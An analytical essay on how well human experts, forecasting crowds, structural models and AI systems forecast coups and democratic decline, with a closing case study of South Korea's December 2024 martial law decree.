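Donald Trump's election win may explain part of the October 2024 gap. The experts thought it at least 75% likely that he would attack the counting of late mail votes, and equally likely that he would encourage violence during voting or counting. Neither happened, probably in part because he won on election night and had no count to dispute. If he had lost, several of the experts' forecasts might have come true together. Little acknowledges that the gap is hard to test statistically when outcomes are linked in this way, but considers it too large and too consistent across surveys to be chance.

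The experts were much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The table sorts the events by the experts' median forecast.

| Median forecast | Events | Occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 40 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 13 | about 1 |
| Above 75% | 16 | 13 |

The middle row is inferred from the other two, which account for 14 of the 15 events (22% of 69). The one event below 50% that happened was the indictment of President Joe Biden's son Hunter by the end of 2023.

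Treating every median above 75% as a warning gives a recall of 87%, a false-alarm rate of 6% and a precision of 81%. Such a warning multiplies the odds of an event by about 16, compared with 4 or 5 for a flag from the Task Force's model in its best decade. This comparison overstates the experts' advantage, because politicians often announce their plans and coup plotters do not. The 75% threshold was also chosen after the results were known. Even if coup warnings were this accurate, more than three-quarters would be false alarms, because the base rate is about 2%.

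### How the error fell from 0.20 to 0.10

The forecasts improved when Little took the median of the experts' answers and then corrected it for pessimism. The table gives the Brier score at each stage.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 |
| Median, corrected | 0.10 |

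Taking the median of several forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose three experts give an event probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, and it does not happen. Their squared errors are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, an average of 0.31, while the median forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25. But the median does not remove a bias that the experts share. If nearly all of their forecasts are too high, the median will be too high as well.

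To correct the shared bias, Little fitted a smooth curve showing how often events with a given median forecast had occurred, then replaced each median with the frequency on the curve. A median of 70% became 41%, and 50% became 14%. Medians near 100% barely changed. High individual forecasts needed more correction than high medians. When a single expert gave an event more than a 90% chance, it happened only 61% of the time.

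Little compares these scores with 0.25, but the base rate is a harder benchmark. Forecasting 22% for every event would have scored 0.17, as good as the uncorrected median and better than the average expert. Nobody knew the base rate in advance, but any constant forecast between about 5% and 39% would have beaten the individual experts' 0.20. Without the correction, the experts' pessimism cancelled out their skill at ranking events.

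The corrected score of 0.10 beats the base rate, but it is an in-sample result. Little fitted the curve to the same 69 events used to score the corrected forecasts, so the curve could adapt to quirks of those events, such as the near-absence of hits between 50% and 75%. A stricter test would fit the curve to three of the surveys and score it on the fourth. The correction also assumes that future questions will be about as alarmist as past ones. If the organisers asked only about events already under way, cutting 70% to 41% would make the forecasts worse.

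Specialists in American politics were the most accurate group of experts, though they still overestimated the risk by almost 20 percentage points. Respondents from outside political science did only slightly better than guessing, as did the quarter of experts who rated US democracy lowest. People who had completed ten or more surveys did better than those who had completed one or two. The link between low ratings and poor forecasts is relevant to the dispute over V-Dem's ratings, although Little notes that it cannot show whether experts have become gloomier over time.

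Public forecasters have been pessimistic too. Those on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, expected Bright Line Watch's experts to rate US democracy at 50 out of 100 at the end of 2025. According to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026), the experts rated it 60, then 56 after US forces captured Venezuela's president in early January.

### The November 2024 forecasts

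The next survey, Bright Line Watch's *America Looks Ahead to a Second Trump Term* (2024), reports the median forecasts of 539 political scientists. Little corrected the medians for nine events that had not yet been settled. Four of the nine now have a reasonably clear outcome, which provides a small test on new events.

| Event | Median | Corrected median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's administration has a prosecution over the 2020 election or 6 January 2021 suspended | 98% | about 98% | Yes |
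| It directs the Justice Department to investigate Biden or another leading Democrat | 75% | above 50% | Yes |
| It fires tens of thousands of civil servants | 63% | between 14% and 41% | Yes |
| The Senate parliamentarian is removed by 30 June 2025 | 50% | 14% | No |

Two of the outcomes require some judgment. In September 2025, Trump publicly told his attorney general to prosecute his opponents, and the Justice Department then charged Letitia James, the Democratic attorney general of New York. James is a leading Democrat on a natural reading of the term, but not under the narrower definition Bright Line Watch later adopted, which covers only presidents, vice presidents, top congressional leaders and managers of a past impeachment. The administration also fired about 25,000 recently hired federal workers in early 2025, though courts ordered many of them reinstated.

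On these four events, the uncorrected medians score 0.11. The corrected ones score between 0.11 and 0.25, depending on the exact values for the second and third events, so the correction did not make the forecasts more accurate and probably made them less so. But this result depends entirely on the mass firings. Without them, the corrected medians score at most 0.09 and the uncorrected ones 0.10.

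It is also too early to score the forecasts fairly. Most of the other events, such as a self-pardon (79%) or an attempt by Trump to stay in power after January 2029 (45%), can happen on any day of his term but cannot be ruled out until it ends. Trump's statement that he is not eligible to run again, for example, does not rule out an attempt to stay in power. Events that happen can therefore be scored years before events that do not, which makes pessimists look better now than they may in 2029.

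More recent questions suggest that the old correction could now be too strong. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of the 37 threats to democracy Metaculus is tracking for 2025–26 had occurred by August 2026. That is 30%, with more than four months to go, compared with 22% of the earlier 69. The shares are only roughly comparable because the questions differ.

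The Metaculus crowd ranked these events fairly well. The five it considered most likely all happened. But it gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post, even though a recently retired vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress. The crowd missed her candidacy, and the question stayed open until AI forecasters pointed it out.

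### A coup in Africa within six months

From August 2024 to October 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its crowd how likely a successful coup in Africa was, and 95 people made 838 forecasts. Each month's forecasts covered roughly the following six months. *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* (2021), published by Foretell, an earlier version of the platform, describes this format. The rolling window keeps forecasts comparable from month to month. With a fixed deadline, a 10% forecast means something different three months before the date than it does two weeks before.

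| Forecasts made | Period covered (approx.) | Final crowd probability | Successful coup? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August–1 October 2024 | October–March | 53% | No | 0.28 |
| October 2024 | November–April | 51% | No | 0.26 |
| November 2024 | December–May | 54% | No | 0.29 |
| December 2024 | January–June | 49% | No | 0.24 |
| January 2025 | February–July | 43% | No | 0.18 |
| February 2025 | March–August | 45% | No | 0.20 |
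| March 2025 | April–September | 41% | No | 0.17 |
| 1 April–12 October 2025 | Rolling; all include October 2025 | 28% | Yes, Madagascar | 0.52 |

The coup in Madagascar grew out of youth protests over water and power cuts, which began on 25 September 2025, according to Newsday (2025). On 11 October an army unit known as CAPSAT publicly backed the protesters. President Andry Rajoelina fled the country, and parliament voted to impeach him. On 14 October CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the unit had taken power and suspended the constitution, according to International IDEA's *Madagascar* (2025). RAND dates the coup to 12 October, when Rajoelina said one was under way, though its note misprints the month as September.

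The crowd's final forecast was its lowest, even though the protests in Madagascar were in their third week. One likely reason is that many of the estimates in the average were made before the protests began. In the last window, 69 people made 463 forecasts over more than six months, or about one per person per month.

### Did the crowd beat a base rate?

The crowd's average Brier score over the eight windows is 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. Whether a constant base-rate forecast would have done better depends on which years the base rate comes from.

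One participant, in a comment on the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) site, counted 1.65 successful coups a year in Africa between 1960 and 2023. If coups occur independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is:

1 − e^(−λt)

This gives 81% for a year and 56% for six months. The participant instead halved the 81% and forecast 40%. Halving gives too low a figure because some years have coups in both halves. In another comment on the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) site, the same person counted from 2000 instead and found about 1.0 successful coups a year, which gives 39% for six months. The nine coups since 2020 listed in the question imply a rate of 1.9 a year, or 62% for six months.

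| Forecast in every window | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 39% (rate since 2000) | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| The crowd's actual forecasts | 0.27 |
| 56% (rate since 1960) | 0.30 |
| 62% (rate since 2020) | 0.35 |

The crowd did worse than the rate since 2000 but better than the other two. The participant who halved 81% also beat the crowd, scoring 0.19, because the arithmetic mistake happened to move the forecast in the right direction.

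These scores rest on very little evidence, because the windows overlap. Six of the seven quiet windows include March 2025. If a coup had succeeded that month, all six would have resolved as "yes", and the crowd would have scored 0.26 on them, compared with 0.37 for the constant forecast of 39%. The comparison therefore depends on the date of one coup. The table also weights all windows equally, although the final one contains six months of forecasts. Weighting each month equally would make the crowd look worse.

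The crowd's falling probabilities are more informative than its score. A 53% chance of a successful coup within six months implies about 1.5 a year, and 28% implies about 0.7, so the crowd more than halved its estimate of the rate after roughly a year without a coup. One quiet year is weak evidence for such a large change. Adding it to the record since 2020 lowers the average from 1.9 coups a year to 1.6, and the six-month risk from 62% to about 55%. The crowd seems to have overreacted to a run of quiet months, although some forecasters may have had good reasons to think particular governments had become safer.

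The question closed when a coup took place in Madagascar, and another followed in Guinea-Bissau the next month. The forecasting programme has since ended, so this crowd will not add to its track record.

### Why a risk for Africa does not identify a country

The probability of at least one coup on the continent combines the risks of 54 countries, and very different sets of country risks can produce the same probability. If every country were equally at risk, a 28% chance would mean a risk of 0.6% for each. If only five countries were at risk, it would mean about 6% for each. The crowd's forecast is consistent with both cases, but an embassy in Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital, would respond to them differently.

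The scoring also rewards people who were right for the wrong reason. In the autumn of 2024, for instance, participants discussed Cameroon. Someone who gave a high probability the following summer because they expected a coup in Cameroon would have received full credit for the coup in Madagascar. A good score on this question would be evidence that a forecaster knows roughly how often coups happen in Africa, but not that they can tell which government is in danger.

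A structural model can identify high-risk countries in advance. Ulfelder's list for 2013 placed Madagascar among the five countries most at risk of a coup, but an annual list could not have included the news that soldiers had joined a protest in the capital. A crowd could have used both kinds of information if the platform had asked about each country separately. That would have required 54 questions, most with probabilities close to zero, and forecasters might not have given each one much attention.

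### Tetlock's studies of experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has the longest record of testing political experts. His *Expert Political Judgment* project collected probability forecasts in the late twentieth century, mostly about events one to five years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports that specialists in the project struggled to do better than experts from other fields. They also had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

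The project did not find that experts merely matched random guessing, which is a much weaker competitor than a base rate. Tetlock and colleagues therefore reject the common reading that experts are no better than chimps throwing darts. The result for leaders is still a reason for caution when consulting a country specialist about a coup. If governments of a certain type lose power irregularly in 2% of years, a specialist's detailed knowledge of the president's rivals may not improve on that 2% estimate, and may make it worse if a vivid story about one rival leads the specialist to raise it to 20%.

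The newer study covers much longer periods. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and generalists about nuclear proliferation over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Both change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy was lower for longer periods, and it fell faster for borders than for proliferation.

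Expertise therefore seems to help with some political questions and not others, and a good short-term record on one subject is weak evidence of accuracy on another. Tetlock and colleagues stress that the evidence is limited, because the samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and the forecasters had little time to think. The study also included no questions about leaders 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues consider it far-fetched that anyone could name the US president that far in advance.

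Calling a leader entrenched is a long-range forecast about leader turnover. Small yearly risks add up over long periods, and people tend to underestimate how fast. A ruler with a 5% chance of losing power each year has a 40% chance of losing it within ten years and a 72% chance within 25. An expert who correctly judges that a ruler is safe this year could easily overestimate the ruler's chance of staying in power for decades.

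Experience in forecasting can partly make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, though neither of the following results is specific to coups. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 short-term questions from a tournament on risks to humanity, including AI, climate change and nuclear war. Specialists did no better than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and both groups clearly beat educated members of the public. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) reports that RAND's 50 selected "Pro" forecasters also consistently outperformed its wider crowd in 2024.

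### What people add to structural models

People can forecast a particular act by a particular person, which no model built on national averages can do. They can also forecast an attempt separately from its success. In July 2026 Bright Line Watch asked its experts to assume that the Justice Department had announced an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile Democrat in 2027–28. The experts put the chance of charges at 79% and the chance of a conviction by the end of 2030 at 7%. The distinction matters because a dataset that recorded only charges would miss cases in which a court stopped the prosecution, as when a federal judge dismissed the case against Letitia James.

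Bright Line Watch suspects that these estimates are also too pessimistic, but it has no earlier answers of this type to correct them with. It cannot simply apply its general correction, because experts who exaggerate the chance of an attempt may be more or less accurate about what follows it.

Human forecasters can also recognise when an election is unlikely to remove a leader. Denis Sassou Nguesso has ruled the Republic of the Congo since 1997, and two of his opponents from the 2016 election were still in prison when he stood again in March 2026. RAND's crowd ended at 100% for his victory, and he won. The forecast was easy, and the 100% figure dates from after the vote. His hold on power was also already secure, and a donor or adviser would need to know which earlier decisions had made it so.

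Human forecasters cannot match a structural model's coverage. Bright Line Watch needs hundreds of academics to follow one country, and few countries have as many specialists as the United States. A model can score 160 countries every month by the same rule. Its builders can also rerun it on past decades to count the false alarms, which is impossible with human forecasters because they already know what happened.

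People's conditional forecasts also don't show what an action would cause. Bright Line Watch's experts expect US democracy to rate 72 out of 100 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, and 49 if a Republican endorsed by Trump wins. The 23-point gap is not an estimate of the winner's effect alone, because a country that elects a Democrat in 2028 may already differ in other ways, such as having a less popular outgoing president or courts that have ruled against him more often.

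## Language models as forecasters and as judges of regimes

A language model with a search tool might cheaply score every country by the same rule, as structural models can, and also react to today's news, as human forecasters can. The Metaculus overview *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the best bots in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 cost about $1.40 per question. At that price, a monthly coup forecast for each of 160 countries would cost about $2,700 a year.

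A system can be good at predicting events, such as estimating the chance that soldiers will seize power by June, and bad at rating how a country is governed now, such as how independent its courts are, or the reverse. A forecaster with no view on the courts can still know that coups tend to recur, and an accurate rating of Hungary's courts in 2018 would not have shown what its government planned for 2020.

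### AI systems against expert human forecasters

On general questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. One source of evidence is ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It takes some of its questions from databases, including ACLED, a record of political violence and protest, and the rest from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including RAND's.

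The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters led the best language model by 0.017 Brier points and projected that the gap would close around November 2026. The gap closed sooner, and in July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often call for judgment about one-off events.

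The superforecasters last took part in 2024 and answered none of the questions that the newest systems did, which weakens the comparison. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the AI systems are being compared with the superforecasters' performance at a single point in the past.

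Another objection is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 entrants did worse than they would have by repeating the price, and that none clearly beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A good score on these questions may therefore owe a lot to the people who set the price. A question about a coup in Togo might have no market, so a system would have to make its own initial estimate.

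Metaculus avoids both problems by having its professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same open questions. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
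| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.94). This is better evidence of parity than the ForecastBench result because it required no adjustment for different questions. However, it applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

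An ordinary chat assistant is probably a weaker forecaster than the systems at the top of these rankings. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that when Metaculus gave many language models the same simple prompt in spring 2026, the best finished 18th in the bot tournament. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems, in which case the difference will not matter for long.

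### What the tournaments leave open about coups

ForecastBench separates database questions from market questions, and Metaculus reports an average over a mixed set, so neither gives separate results for coups or other rare political events. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) comes closest to assessing how well language models forecast political questions. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close, and AI systems held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. He works with a company that makes one of these systems, but the standings are public.

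AI forecasters have also shown signs of skill on individual political questions. For example, they found a retired vice admiral's run for Congress that the Metaculus crowd had missed. Finding it took careful reading of the news, which should help in forecasting coups too, at least when the preparations or the unrest are visible.

An overall score could easily hide poor forecasts of rare events. Suppose 5 of 100 questions are about coups that each have a true risk of 2%, and a system gives all five a 10% chance. These forecasts are five times too high, but they add only 0.0064 (0.08²) to the system's expected Brier score on each of the five questions, and 0.0003 to its average over all 100. The lead that superforecasters once had on ForecastBench was about fifty times as large as this increase in the average. A system could match them overall and still flag several times too many countries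 as coup risks.

Results on ordinary questions also don't settle how well AI systems make conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the open problems.

### Why past coups make poor test questions

Researchers can test a structural model on earlier decades by withholding the later data, as Ward and Beger did with their coup models. A language model, however, is trained on text written up to a certain date, its training cutoff, and that text describes coups that had already happened by then. If a model trained in 2025 "predicts" the 2023 coup in Niger, it may be reproducing accounts of the coup from its training text.

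Telling a model to ignore what it has learned does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers asked models to pretend they did not know the outcomes and found a 52% gap in Brier scores.

Hindsight can also help a model that does not recall the event being forecast. A model trained on accounts of the coups in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger has learned that the risk of coups in the Sahel was much higher after 2020, which forecasters at the end of 2019 did not know. It would probably give Burkina Faso a high risk for 2022 even if it could not recall that year's two coups.

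Search can also leak later information into a test. Forecasting systems search for news, and in a test on past events they should find only articles published before the date of the question. Date filters often fail because search engines record wrong dates and websites update old pages. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one system in which about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. Even that rate could distort a test on coups, since a single later article can reveal who is president.

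These leaks undermined early claims that AI had caught up with expert forecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists three faults in those studies: small samples, events from before the training cutoff, and search results from after the outcome. One system appeared to beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.093 against 0.095. Its lead depended on correcting its probabilities but not the crowd's, and an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

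A sound test needs events that are decided after the model's training data end, and a system with search must not see anything published after the question date. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to ask about future events. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says ForecastBench is free of contamination for this reason.

Testing a language model's forecasts of future coups takes a long time. A year of forecasts for 160 countries would measure its false-alarm rate quite well, because nearly all the countries would have no coup attempt, but the estimate of its recall would be based on only about four attempts. Collecting 20 attempts would take around five years, and developers would have replaced the model several times by then. Results for one version might not apply to the next, so false alarms and misses are much harder to establish for a language model than for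 a structural model, where researchers can count them over decades.

### Nemkova's test on 22 countries

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested two older language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on the escalation of armed conflict in 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026. For each country and month, the models had to predict whether conflict deaths over 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. The models received only the country's name and the period.

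The study's target is conflict deaths, not coups. Many coups kill nobody, and a war can escalate while the government stays in power. Escalation is also far more common than coups, occurring in 132 of the 660 test cases (20%). The study is relevant because it shows how a language model may answer a question about a country when it has no current news.

Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent or protest event, which was 0.29 for Myanmar and 63.9 for Israel. In the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases, and 53 of them escalated. In the four with the most coverage (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o did not predict escalation in any of the 120 cases, so it missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

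For comparison, Nemkova fitted a logistic regression to eleven numbers describing recent violence, such as total deaths and whether they were rising. The regression's inputs did not identify the country. Nemkova also tried a simple rule that predicted escalation if deaths in the past two weeks were more than 1.3 times those in the two weeks before.

The table combines all 22 countries, using counts derived from the study's published rates. F1 weights precision and recall equally, and the last column shows how much a "yes" multiplies the odds of escalation.

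| Forecast | Caught (of 132) | False alarms (of 528) | Precision | F1 | Effect on odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 132 | 528 | 20% | 0.33 | ×1.0 |
| Rising-deaths rule | 43 | 106 | 29% | 0.31 | ×1.6 |
| Regression | 78 | 178 | 30% | 0.40 | ×1.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 110 | 346 | 24% | 0.37 | ×1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 205 | 25% | 0.34 | ×1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 with event counts | 42 | 159 | 21% | 0.25 | ×1.1 |
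| GPT-4o with event counts | 24 | 130 | 16% | 0.17 | ×0.7 |

(Nemkova gives GPT-4o an F1 of 0.33 without event counts, but the results for individual countries imply 0.34.)

The regression beat both language models overall, but its forecasts were weak. Escalation followed only 30% of its "yes" forecasts, compared with a base rate of 20%. F1 is also a poor measure here, because always answering "yes" scores better than the rising-deaths rule even though it gives no information.

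Nemkova concludes that the language models sort countries into categories rather than forecast. The results for individual countries support this. Llama gave the same answer in all 30 test months for 18 of the 22 countries, and GPT-4o did so for 14. Their answers could help to identify violent countries but were almost no help in predicting when the violence would get worse.

However, the models had little chance to do better. Their training data end partway through the study period, and a country's name gives no information about what happened there after that, whereas the regression had the latest death counts. The paper states at one point that the language models had all the information the regression had, but its description of the test contradicts this.

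Asking for "yes" or "no" also hid any ability the models had to estimate risk. In the four heavily covered countries, violence escalated in only 4% of cases, so a forecaster who knew the true risk would have answered "no" every time, as GPT-4o did. Llama's answers are harder to justify, because it said "yes" in all 210 cases from little-covered countries and was wrong three times out of four. If Nemkova had asked for probabilities, the answers would have shown whether either model could distinguish a 4% risk from a 25% one.

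Nemkova then gave the models the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months. This improved the results in the heavily covered countries, where GPT-4o now correctly predicted three of the five escalations, but made them worse overall. GPT-4o's "yes" answers became worse than random, since escalation followed only 16% of them. The models still had less information than the regression, because they were given counts of events but not deaths, and the counts stopped before the most recent weeks.

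The link to media coverage is less certain. Nemkova suspects that the models learned too little about neglected wars, but could not inspect their training data. The coverage measure also divides the number of articles by the number of violent events, so Poland and Belarus count as heavily covered partly because they had so few events. The models may simply have answered "yes" for countries they associated with war. GPT-4o answered "yes" every month for Haiti, Mali and Sudan, which had middling coverage.

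Nemkova tested two models from 2024, neither of which could search, so the results don't establish how well current systems forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that another system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse in a live test without search, so Nemkova's study left out one of the factors that matter most. But search helps only if there is relevant coverage to find. Most recent coup attempts took place in sub-Saharan Africa, where English-language coverage is often thin. The news data behind Beger and colleagues' monthly model had the same gap. A system that forecasts well on questions about Washington or Kyiv may find so little about Bangui that it has barely more information than it would without search.

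### Rating regimes from a country's name

The other ability is judging how a country is governed now. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 questions that V-Dem puts to its experts. One is about media bias against the opposition, with answers from 0 (the media cover only the official party) to 4 (they cover all newsworthy parties more or less impartially). The models answered 54 questions on 171 countries for 2023, given only the country's name, the year, and the question with its answer scale.

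Within a typical country, GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.64 with V-Dem's codes, and Llama's had a correlation of 0.50. This measures whether a model gives high scores to the same features of a country as the experts do. A model could do fairly well on this measure without knowing much about the country, because some features may get high scores almost everywhere. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the model's scores are too high or too low overall.

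GPT-4o usually rated countries as less democratic than V-Dem's experts did, while Llama almost always rated them as more democratic. GPT-4o's average rating was below the experts' in about 80% of countries, by 0.28 of a step overall. Llama's was above the experts' in 97% of countries, by half a step.

Both models made larger errors where the experts disagreed more with one another, so subtracting a constant would not correct the errors. The models matched the experts almost perfectly on countries like Denmark and Switzerland, where the experts largely agree, but the gaps were much wider for countries like Rwanda and Libya. Experts tend to disagree most about poor and undemocratic countries, so the models were least dependable in many of the places where judgments about entrenchment are most needed.

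Averaging the two models' ratings cut the typical difference to about 0.1 of a step, and the difference no longer grew with disagreement among the experts. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 for the average and 0.63 for GPT-4o alone, so averaging had almost no effect on it. Averaging cancelled opposite biases but added no information about individual countries. It also worked only because one model rated countries too high. The three newer models tested in the paper all rate countries lower than the experts do, so averaging them would leave a bias.

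Weidmann and colleagues call these gaps differences rather than errors because nobody knows the true values. If V-Dem's experts have become too pessimistic, as Little and Meng suspect, GPT-4o's lower ratings would be even further from the truth than theirs.

### Codes that had changed since the previous year

Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the test on 53 of the indicators in the same 171 countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, and JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. They also rescored the two older models' answers. GPT-6 Luna and Qwen are fairly cheap models and answered with reasoning turned off, so stronger systems might do better.

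The table shows how often each model gave exactly the same code as V-Dem, first for all 9,041 codes and then for the 877 that had changed since 2022.

| Model | Average difference from V-Dem | Same code, all | Same code, changed | Within one step, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | −0.16 | 54% | 36% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.09 | 52% | 38% | 91% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.17 | 51% | 35% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | −0.28 | 49% | 36% | 90% |
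| Llama 3.1 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% | 82% |

All five models did worse on the changed codes, possibly because they partly recall published ratings. V-Dem's data are public, and reports and news articles repeat its conclusions. A model that has learned that Denmark's courts are independent will be right about Denmark year after year without assessing anything. If a country changes, the remembered answer becomes wrong. A high score across all countries can therefore come mostly from places where last year's answer is still correct.

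Recall could have helped the older models too. V-Dem published its 2023 codes after GPT-4o's and Llama's training data ended, so those models could not have memorised them, but earlier years' codes were already public. Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that the three newer models may have seen the 2023 codes. If so, it helped them little on the codes that had changed, where they matched V-Dem 35% to 38% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o.

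The best model matched 54% of V-Dem's codes for 2023. Copying the 2022 codes would have matched about 90%, because only about 10% changed between the two years, so the models were not simply reproducing V-Dem's table. Last year's rating is a much better guide to how V-Dem rates a country's courts than the answer from any of these models, although it misses every change.

The drop on changed codes could have other causes. Countries in flux may be harder for anyone to judge, including the experts. A code can also change because a country was already near the line between two answers, and a model could easily choose the wrong one. A sharper test of recall would check whether a model's wrong answers on changed codes tend to match the 2022 codes.

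JEV's errors are large compared with the changes a rater has to detect to tell where a country is heading. On average, about 5 of a country's 53 codes changed between 2022 and 2023, while JEV got about 24 of the 53 wrong. Most of its errors were only one step, but a real decline in one year may also be only one step on a few indicators. Hungary's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 0.30 in ten years, an average of 0.03 a year. A rater could score Hungary roughly right every year and still miss the decline.

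Some of these errors might cancel out when a model's ratings of the same country are compared over time. If a model always rates Rwanda's elections one step too low, its ratings could still fall when the elections get worse. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four models score the power of the state and of civil society in twelve countries, decade by decade, and compared the scores with V-Dem's.

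Agreement with V-Dem was again weaker for changes than for levels. For the power of civil society in China, the rank correlation was 0.89 for levels and 0.66 for changes between decades. For France, the figures were 0.87 and 0.40. On state power, the correlation for changes was close to zero in most countries, partly because the V-Dem measure Songhori used, control over territory, barely changes in established states. Songhori also notes that V-Dem's data were almost certainly in the models' training material. Since even decade-long changes were harder to match than levels, changes over a few months are likely to be even harder to match.

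Published ratings also miss recent changes. V-Dem rates each year after that year ends, so a government that captures its election commission in February may not have a lower public score until the following spring. An AI system deciding in June whether to help that government must judge the change from the news. If nothing has changed in a country since its last rating, that rating is usually good enough.

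The models' confidence is not always a reliable guide to which ratings need checking. GPT-6 Luna gave its chosen codes an average probability of 91%, but only 52% of them matched V-Dem's. JEV was much better calibrated, and its stated probabilities differed from its actual rate of agreement by an average of 6 percentage points. Even so, when a JEV code that matched V-Dem's was compared with one that did not, the matching code had the higher probability only 69% of the time.

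Models may do better when they are given documents to read. When Denney and DiGiuseppe had the three newer models read British party manifestos sentence by sentence, the resulting positions on economic policy correlated with expert placements at 0.97 to 0.98. Placing 18 manifestos on a left–right scale is much easier than judging whether a court has lost its independence, but the result suggests a better test for regime ratings. Researchers could give a model laws, court rulings and news reports from a year that V-Dem has not yet rated, ask which ratings should change, and compare its answers with the experts' ratings when they are published.

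## South Korea's martial law decree of December 2024

South Korean courts have spent two years examining how President Yoon Suk Yeol came to declare martial law on 3 December 2024. Forecasters can use the courts' findings to compare the risk suggested beforehand by the country's traits with the risk suggested by the conduct of particular people, and to separate what was public at the time from what came out later.

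### The decree and the court cases

Yoon, a conservative, faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly. The Democratic Party had rejected many of his bills and begun impeachment proceedings against a series of officials. Yoon announced martial law on television late in the evening. The decree banned all political activity, and soldiers and police moved to block access to the Assembly and the National Election Commission, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026). The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, told military counterintelligence officers to arrest 14 politicians, including the Assembly's speaker and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) report on the later verdict.

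Under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly can lift martial law. Enough lawmakers broke through the blockade to vote to lift it, and the cabinet ended martial law about six hours after Yoon declared it. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended him from office, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, according to ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026). Lee won the early election that followed.

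*Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) counts ten criminal cases against Yoon, eight of them unresolved at the start of December 2026. The table lists the judgments most relevant to the decree.

| Date (2026) | Court | Judgment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Seoul Central District Court | Life in prison for Yoon for leading an insurrection | Appeal verdict due 26 January 2027 |
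| 9 July | Supreme Court | Seven years for Yoon for obstructing his arrest, bypassing ministers and falsifying the proclamation | Final |
| 19 November | Supreme Court | Overturns a 15-year sentence for the prime minister, Han Duck-soo | Back at the High Court |
| 26 November | Supreme Court | Upholds Yoon's acquittal on a perjury charge | Final |
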